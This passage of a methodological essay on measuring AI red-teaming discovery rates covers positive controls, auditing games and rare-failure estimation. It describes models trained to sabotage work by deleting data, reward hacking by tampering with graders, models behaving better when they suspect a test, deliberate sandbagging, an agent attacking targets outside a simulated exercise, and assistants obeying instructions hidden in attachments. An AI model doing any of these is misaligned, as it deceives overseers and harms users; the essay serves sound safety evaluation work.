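False alarms can make q₀ this high. If they are equally common with both models and independent of real discoveries, the search with rates of 0.9 and 0.85 really finds the behaviour in only a third of its runs on the unsafe model (1 − 0.10/0.15). The reports from its other runs on that model are false alarms.

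Careful confirmation removes most false alarms and brings q₀ close to zero. The formula then simplifies to (1 − q₁)<sup>n</sup>, so if q₁ is 0.3, nine runs that find nothing cut the odds to about a twenty-fifth of their earlier value.

The number of empty runs needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, Kaur's rule is to release the model only once the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, that takes three empty runs of the search with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and 12 of the search with rates of 0.9 and 0.85.

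A clean result on a fixed list of prompts is much weaker evidence when failures are rare. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000, a clean result on all 520 AdvBench prompts gives only 0.38 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. It would take about 4,400 prompts to match a single empty run of the best search in the table. If failures are more common, with rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result gives 3.8 bits.

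### Measuring the search on a known unsafe model

A tester can measure q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour. The tester runs the same search on it, with the same budget, judge and confirmation procedure, and counts the runs that find the behaviour. Anthropic used a similar design on a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. It ran an automated red-teaming procedure 100 times independently at each stage of training.

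The control needs many runs too. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, the estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. If q₁ is 0.68 and there are no false alarms, a run that finds nothing on the real target provides 1.7 bits of evidence, compared with 3.3 bits if q₁ is 0.9.

With two controls, a report could state quite specifically what an empty search rules out. Suppose 20 runs on the real target find nothing, while the same search finds the behaviour in 18 of 20 runs on an easy control and 3 of 20 on a hard one. The empty runs practically rule out a problem as easy to find as the easy control's. If the search's true success rate on the hard control is 15%, they also cut the odds of a problem that hard to find to about a twenty-sixth of their earlier value. These results give no figure for a problem harder to find than either.

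### Auditing games

Most of the published controls come from auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden problem and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its replies during training. Three of four human teams found this objective. People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

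AI agents can start afresh on each run, so researchers can measure how often they succeed. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had an outer process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

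Neither rate is high enough to make finding nothing reassuring. Even with no false alarms, a single run that found nothing would reduce the odds of such an objective by only 13%, and a combined search that found nothing would reduce them by slightly less than half. The true rates may also be lower, because Bricken and colleagues used the same game while developing the agent.

The improvement from combining runs is smaller than it looks. Just four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. Either the parallel agents tended to fail together, or the process that combined their findings sometimes failed to select the right answer.

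In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A human auditor, who didn't know which models were which, then had two hours to study the results and classified all five correctly.

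The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage, and the scores for individual conversations almost always reflected it, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The human found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A tester should do the same before reporting that a search found nothing.

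### Planted behaviours in 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides many more controls. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, deferring to users who are wrong and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

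An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

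The averages conceal enormous differences between behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | With an extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Scepticism about AI regulation, in one of the four models with it | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 (varied text openings) |

Petri is Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which turns short instructions into long test conversations. Here the agent received summaries and transcripts of conversations that Petri had held with the target. This helped with deference but hurt with animal welfare, because agents that read the summaries explored less on their own.

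### Runs that share a blind spot

An average success rate can make a search that finds nothing look far more convincing than it is. Chat alone finds the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and the scepticism about regulation in one of 16. If an unsafe model is equally likely to have one or the other, the average rate is 50%. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, ten runs that found nothing would cut the odds that the model is unsafe to about a thousandth of their starting value. With the separate rates, the same ten runs cut the odds only to about a quarter, because the model may have the behaviour that chat rarely finds.

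Ten empty runs would cut the odds only to about a quarter. They practically rule out the animal-welfare behaviour, but ten runs would miss the scepticism about regulation 52% of the time. The runs are independent in that they share no memory, but they all use the same method, so they are all bad at finding the same behaviour.

Changing the method helps much more than adding runs. For the scepticism about regulation, one run that finds nothing with the varied text openings is stronger evidence than 40 such runs with chat alone. The results with Petri show that adding a new method is safer than replacing the old one. Testers should apply the formula separately to each kind of control and pay most attention to the kind their search finds least often.

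### Are planted behaviours realistic?

A positive control is useful only if the search would find a natural problem about as often as the planted one. Planted behaviours may be easier to find because they come from narrow training on one topic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training leaves clear traces inside a model. Treutlein and colleagues also did not try to teach their saboteurs to hide.

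Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural ones, since developers don't normally train a model to deny its faults. The method of planting makes a large difference. The agent's success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tester with a single control can't know where a natural problem would fall in that range, so several controls of varying difficulty are much better than one.

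A model that behaves better when it suspects a test causes a more serious problem, because a control that never suspects anything will make q₁ look too high. If the control gives a q₁ of 0.9, but the real target notices the test in 80% of runs and avoids the behaviour in those runs, the target's true q₁ is 0.18. With no false alarms, each empty run multiplies the odds by 0.82, rather than the 0.1 the tester assumes.

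If the target notices the test every time, extra runs add nothing. Kaur describes this as a bottleneck, because all the evidence depends on one decision by the model about how to behave under test. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained considered in its written reasoning whether a situation was "real or a test", but none of them had learned to behave well in tests. Anthropic made the conversations in *Petri 2.0* (2026) more realistic, partly to make them harder to recognise as tests. Measuring how much this helps would require a control that also recognises tests.

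Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built a control for a related problem. They trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests of ability, and a second team had to tell these models apart from harmless decoys. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the models' replies alone were not enough to identify the underperforming models.

### Estimating the false-report rate

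Measuring q₀ requires a model known to be acceptable, and nobody can be sure that a real model is. The harmless models in the sabotage experiment misbehaved more than the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the auditor rated them up to 50% likely to be saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated agent would have identified all three saboteurs without help if the comparison models had behaved as well as the public one. The measured q₀ therefore depends on which comparison model is used.

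Small experiments also leave both rates very uncertain. Correctly clearing two out of two harmless models is consistent with a q₀ as high as 78%, and catching three out of three saboteurs is consistent with a q₁ as low as 37%. The conversations in which models wrote about their plans for sabotage are much better evidence than the perfect score.

AuditBench could supply better estimates of q₀. Any one behaviour, such as flattery, was not planted in 52 of the 56 models. At 16 runs each, those models give 832 runs in which a guess of "flattery" would normally be a false report. Some of those guesses might be correct, because the original Llama model had quirks of its own.

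Kaur notes that an upper limit on q₀ gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence from an empty run. If q₁ is 0.9, raising q₀ from zero to 0.1 reduces that evidence only from 3.32 to 3.17 bits. A tester who confirms every finding can usually accept a rough limit. The exception is when acceptable models also show the behaviour occasionally, because the tester then has to state how much of it is acceptable.

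### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Repeated sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 30,000 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure in a model that fails on one prompt in 10,000. Several recent methods are meant to estimate such rates from far fewer samples.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, which can be measurable even when it is tiny and no sampled reply is unsafe. They then examine how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

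In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts typically has a probability of 10<sup>-6</sup>, and the worst of 1,000 has 10<sup>-4</sup>. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

Jones, Tong and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the worst prompt, though, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones.

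*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates over the number of attempts instead. It assumes that the success rates of different harmful requests follow a beta distribution. The share of requests that fail in all N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N<sup>−α</sup>, where α depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero. If α is 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts this share to about a tenth. Under this formula, every request eventually succeeds, so it will overestimate the risk if the model never answers some of them.

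Other methods make the failure more common and then correct the estimate for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives more harmful replies. If the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in ten, each such reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000.

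Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once with its most likely words, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. An automatic judge classified the replies, so false alarms could have inflated the second figure. Innocuous rewording of a request could change its rate of harmful replies by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

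Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model directly, without needing any starting examples of the failure. They tested the method on more than 300 rare events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples from GPT-2, a very small model, typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. Training required additional computation.

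Importance sampling can also miss failures. If the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will show the error. Yang and colleagues could detect such errors because they knew the true probabilities. They used models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether the method works as well on frontier models.

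Eshra and colleagues use a method that works without access to the model's internals. They start with random prompts and keep the 10% that produce the most extreme replies. They then generate variations of those prompts that produce replies at least as extreme, and repeat. If two such rounds are followed by a batch in which 30% of replies pass the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies.

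| Method | What varies | Access needed | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Tong and colleagues | Prompts | Reply probabilities, or many replies per prompt | Real prompts differ from the test prompts |
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Model internals | The altered model misses some failures |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Model internals and training | The altered model misses some failures |
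| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Replies only | The behaviour has no intermediate degrees |

The last method suits overlong replies because a reply can be too long by degrees. It would be harder to use for a behaviour that is either present or absent, such as deleting a database. Its random prompts do not resemble users' messages, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

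The extrapolation by Jones, Tong and colleagues is probably the most useful of these methods for a tester whose search found nothing, because it can use the prompts that failed. If the worst prompts' probabilities of producing the behaviour rise steeply as the test grows, the empty result is largely due to the small number of attempts. The tester would still have to generate the test prompts independently, because an attacker that learns from each reply doesn't draw its prompts from a fixed distribution.

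## What red-teaming reports publish now and whether they should publish these rates

Readers can work out a discovery rate per run only if a safety report gives the number of runs, the configuration and a count for each behaviour. Some recent reports give most of this. Others give percentages of prompts, messages or test scenarios, which readers can't convert into a rate per run.

### Break-ins to a simulated network

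Some of the clearest figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Each run is one attempt by the model.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The chart's notes give the number of runs behind each line. The lines for three models average ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three other models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, so readers can see that there is less evidence on those models at the larger budget.

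If the true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing, and the institute would then have reported that no model could complete the range. Even with ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate is wide, from 7% to 65%.

The December results were much more uniform. Zero Energy is a harder range with no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Because the reason is public, readers can decide whether to leave that run out or count it as a failure, which would make the rate 92%.

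Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true rate of at least 74%, but only under the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Every run had this error, so more runs would not have reduced its effect. The result is good evidence of how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra gets in with the head start, but much weaker evidence of how it would do without one.

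AISI also gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That run seems to be the source of the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline isn't wrong, but the median, more than three times the cost of that run, is a better guide to what the next run would cost.

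"Solved the range" is only one finding, though. Twelve successes could all come from the same weakness or from several different ones. Anyone trying to secure the network would want a separate count for each route the model took.

### Scores per attempt and per scenario

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security startup's own safety tests, states what its main percentages measure. The chemical misuse score is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about half the time. The real figure could be well below that because some requests are much harder to get past the safeguards than others, or well above it because a persistent attacker learns from failures.

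Another score covers reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that grades it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

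The headline scores don't show how many runs each model had. If every scenario had been run five times, for 125 runs per model, every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, but Claude Opus 5.5's is 4.1%. Some scenarios must have had more or fewer than five runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% doesn't necessarily mean that it cheated in exactly one run.

The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happened in. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. Gray Swan publishes its data for each environment, which helps, although several scenarios can share an environment.

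Repeating the same scenarios also provides less information about new ones than the number of runs suggests. Kaur recommends a standard correction for this:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different scenarios) to 1 (identical). With 125 runs, five for each of 25 scenarios, and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 42. The correction matters if the score is meant to predict behaviour in scenarios outside the test. It isn't needed to estimate how often the model cheats in those 25 scenarios alone, because each repeat then counts as a full run.

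This test has no attacker searching for new ways to make the agent cheat, so each scenario's rate is closer to a replay rate than a discovery rate.

People do search for successful attacks in Gray Swan's public competitions. In one set of figures on the tracker, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every message had had a 2.8% chance of success, nearly everyone who sent 200 messages would have succeeded at least once. The share of messages that succeed and the share of people who succeed are very different, so it is useful that Gray Swan published the counts for both.

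A count of things a model did "at least once" is harder to interpret than an average success rate. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, includes both in its list of key outcomes. On one set of tests, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On another, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once, but the list doesn't give the number of attempts. If all the challenges were equally hard, 20 of 22 would fit a success rate per attempt of 91% with one attempt at each challenge, 38% with five, or 21% with ten.

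### What developers disclose

Kaur checked nine public documents about frontier models for the basic numbers. Only one result in all nine had both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how much the trials depended on one another, which readers need to know before they can calculate an interval.

That is a poor record, although Kaur calls the review preliminary. At least one of the nine documents, the Claude 2 model card, dates from 2023, so the review is only a rough guide to what developers publish now.

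Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each type of harm, including the unit of a trial, the number of trials, the number of harmful results, the number of replies per prompt, and the procedure's success rate on a positive control. Laboratories already have the counts, but several other fields need new experiments, such as the success rate on attacks unlike those in the main test, contrary to Kaur's claim that a laboratory already has everything the template asks for. Kaur also writes that laboratories often build positive controls but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

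Completing the template for a whole system card would take a lot of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, AI self-improvement and safeguards, with several evaluations under some of these headings. Filling in twenty-two fields for every harm in every section would produce a document few people would read. Publishing the raw counts and the configuration would be a more realistic minimum.

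### The same words for different rates

Research papers on automated red-teaming already report "discovery" and "reproducibility", but they use these terms to mean different things. Wei and colleagues define the discovery rate as the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities found per unit of time. They describe their method's discovery rate as 3.9 times higher than that of human experts, because it found 47 vulnerabilities and the experts found 12 with the same number of queries. A method could have a high discovery rate by this definition and still miss a particular vulnerability in most runs.

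*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that chooses each test based on the results of earlier ones. It first tests a broad range of risks, then concentrates on those that have produced failures. The paper reports a "discovered failure rate", but warns that this does not estimate how often failures happen in real use.

The gap can be large. If a model failed half the tests in one risk category and none in nine others, a fixed set of 100 tests, ten per category, would produce five failures on average. A search that tried each category once and then used its other 90 tests on the weak one would produce about 45.

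CART's judge model also gives each failure a reproducibility score when it assesses the test, along with scores for severity and confidence. The reproducibility score is therefore a prediction of whether the failure would happen again, and it may be a poor one. Sending the prompt another 20 times would directly measure how often the failure recurs.

| Source | Term | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
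| Wei and colleagues | Discovery rate | Distinct vulnerabilities found per unit of time |
| Wei and colleagues | Reproducibility rate | Whether a vulnerability appears again in independent trials |
| Zhang and colleagues | Discovered failure rate | Failures among the tests the search chose |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reproducibility | The judge model's rating of a failure |
| Jones, Zhang and colleagues | Reproducible | Harm in at least one of five fresh attempts |
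| Park and Yun | Rediscoveries | Number of five repeated runs that found a known bug |

Only the last row gives a discovery rate per run. The other measures have some use, but a requirement to publish "the discovery rate" would achieve little unless it defined that term.

CART would make repeated runs fairly easy to report. It saves every prompt, response and verdict, and its settings include the attacker, the judge and the random seed. A tester would have to clear CART's memory before each repeat.

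### What publishing the rates would achieve

Reports should publish these rates mainly because they help readers tell a better method from a lucky run. Wei and colleagues removed or weakened parts of their system to see what each contributed. The full version found 47 vulnerabilities, compared with 46 when the rule for covering all the risk categories was weakened and 44 when it was removed. The table gives only one count for each version, and identical searches could easily differ by five or more, so these differences might be due to luck. Removing the rule also reduced the number of categories in which the search found failures from six to two. That looks more like a real effect, and ten runs of each version would show whether it is.

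Developers also need the rates to check whether a repair worked. Wei and colleagues replayed their confirmed prompts against several defences and measured how many each one blocked. That is a sensible first check, but developers need to run the search again to find out whether other prompts still produce the behaviour. If the search found a behaviour in six of ten runs before the repair and in none of ten afterwards, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. A drop from three of ten to none is much weaker evidence, since chance would produce a difference that large about 20% of the time.

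Publishing the rates can expose cherry-picking too, but only if the report covers every run. If a search finds some behaviour in 10% of its runs, a developer who does five batches of ten runs has an 88% chance of getting at least one batch with no discoveries. The developer could then publish only that batch, in a table that is accurate. Kaur recommends that developers register the types of harm, the sampling plan and the decision rule before they decide whether to release a model. For a red-teaming report, it would be enough to publish the planned number of runs in advance and account for any that are missing.

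### Objections to requiring them

A developer who sees an agent delete a customer's files doesn't need to repeat the run to decide that the agent needs fixing. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming was traditionally a way to learn what a system's weaknesses are and which attacks work. They criticise the use of success rates to compare systems or attacks.

Kaur supports this objection with a calculation. If a procedure would wrongly report a reproduced failure only 1% of the time, one such report multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 100. When the behaviour is very rare, no number of clean results can settle whether the model is capable of it.

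I think this objection is correct and should limit any requirement to publish these rates. A single confirmed failure justifies a warning and usually a repair, but it can't show which of 30 failures to repair first or whether the repair worked.

**The money could buy a broader search.** Twelve runs at AISI's median price cost roughly $2,000. A team might learn more by spending that on a different attacker or another language, and during early exploration it usually should. But each repeated run can also find something the others missed. Making one run longer may achieve less. When Wei and colleagues doubled their limit from 1,000 prompts to 2,000, the count rose only from 47 to 49. With no limit it reached 52, which their efficiency figures imply took about 4,700 prompts. The exact gains are uncertain because each figure is a single count.

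A team can save money by exploring widely with single runs and then repeating only the configurations that support a published claim. It can also vary the number of runs, for example with optstop, a free tool from AISI that keeps an evaluation running where the uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Stopping when an estimate is precise is much safer than stopping when the result looks good, but the team should still choose the stopping rule in advance.

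**A discovery rate depends on the search as much as on the model.** In the *CART* experiments, different pairings of attacker and judge led the search to different failures. It would therefore be a mistake to compare one laboratory's discovery rate of 30% with another's 20%.

Comparisons are more useful when one team applies the same search to several models. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI used Petri to simulate cybersecurity exercises and checked whether models attacked targets outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the rates measure how often GPT-6 Astra attempts these attacks. Users of the public version would see fewer completed attacks.

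**A weak search produces reassuringly low rates.** This is the most serious objection, because requiring developers to publish the rates could encourage weak searches. If a regulator approved models with discovery rates below 5%, the easiest way to comply would be to use a bad attacker. Regulators should not set such a pass mark. A low rate deserves attention only if the report also shows how often the same search succeeds on a positive control. Independent testers would also help, since they have less reason to prefer a weak attacker.

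**Detailed tables could help attackers.** An attacker who reads "issues a forbidden refund, 7 of 10 runs" learns that the behaviour is worth pursuing, especially if the replay rate is also high. The row doesn't reveal the prompt, though. Gray Swan, for example, publishes scores for each model but keeps its test items private. Developers can delay publishing the row until they have fixed the problem. For subjects such as biological weapons, they could publish only the broad category and give the full table to an outside evaluator.

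Together, these objections are good reasons not to demand repeated runs for every reported failure. They are much weaker when a report compares two models or attackers, claims that a fix worked, or presents a search that found no failures as evidence of safety. Those claims depend on how often failures occur, so the report should include the counts.

### An example table

The numbers in this example are invented. A retailer tests a customer-service assistant that can look up orders, issue refunds and close accounts. In configuration A, the attacker model sends single messages. In configuration B, the same attacker holds conversations of up to 20 messages. Each configuration gets ten fresh runs of 500 queries. A run costs $40 for A and $90 for B.

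To confirm each behaviour, the testers save the first successful prompt or conversation from every run that found it and replay each one 20 times.

| Behaviour | Configuration | Runs that found it | 95% interval | Successful replays | Median queries to first discovery | Search cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's address | A | 9 of 10 | 55% to 100% | 27 of 180 | 45 | $44 |
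| | B | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 38 of 200 | 30 | $90 |
| Issues a forbidden refund | A | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | 34 of 40 | Over 500 | $200 |
| | B | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | 120 of 140 | 280 | $129 |
| Obeys instructions hidden in an attachment | A | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% | 41 of 80 | Over 500 | $100 |
| | B | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 29 of 60 | Over 500 | $300 |
| Closes an account without asking | A | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | None saved | Over 500 | No discoveries |
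| | B | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 3 of 20 | Over 500 | $900 |

The median covers all ten runs, so it is "over 500" when fewer than half found the behaviour. The last column is the cost of all ten runs divided by the number that succeeded. Below the table, the retailer would list the versions of the attacker, assistant and judge, the temperature, the dates, the grouping rule and any interrupted runs.

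It would also report a positive control. Suppose the retailer trained a copy of the assistant to close accounts without asking, and the search found this behaviour in one of ten runs under A and eight of ten under B. A's zero in the table would then be very weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, because a search with a 10% success rate per run misses it in all ten runs about 35% of the time.

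Nearly every run gets the assistant to reveal an address, but the saved prompts work less than 20% of the time. A few failed replays after a repair would therefore be weak evidence that the repair worked, so the retailer should rerun the search. The forbidden refund is harder to find with single messages, but a saved prompt for it works about 85% of the time, so the prompt could spread quickly once a customer posted it online.

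Long conversations look much better at producing forbidden refunds, with seven discoveries against two. But if the two configurations were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The retailer could reasonably use B for its next search, but it shouldn't announce that B is better without more runs. The results show no sign of a difference for hidden instructions, and A costs much less.

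The assistant closed an account without asking in only one of the 20 runs. The retailer should still fix this behaviour first if a wrongly closed account would do the most harm. The table doesn't include severity, which can't be inferred from a low discovery rate.

### Small budgets and single runs

A team that can afford only five runs of one configuration could publish a short entry for each behaviour, such as this invented one:

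> The assistant revealed another customer's address at least once in 4 of 5 runs of 500 single messages. One saved prompt worked in 2 of 10 replays. The search cost $200 in total. The attacker, assistant and judge versions, settings and dates are listed below.

The team should report counts, such as "4 of 5 runs", because "80%" makes five runs look more precise than they are. If even five runs are too expensive, replaying the saved prompts is usually the best use of the remaining money, at least for a chatbot.

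A single run is enough to show that a failure can happen, to justify fixing it, or to try out a new attacker before running a full experiment. It can also be enough in routine testing during development, where a missed failure may turn up in the next day's run. The report should still make clear that there was only one run, give its budget and settings, and include a replay count for each failure the run found.
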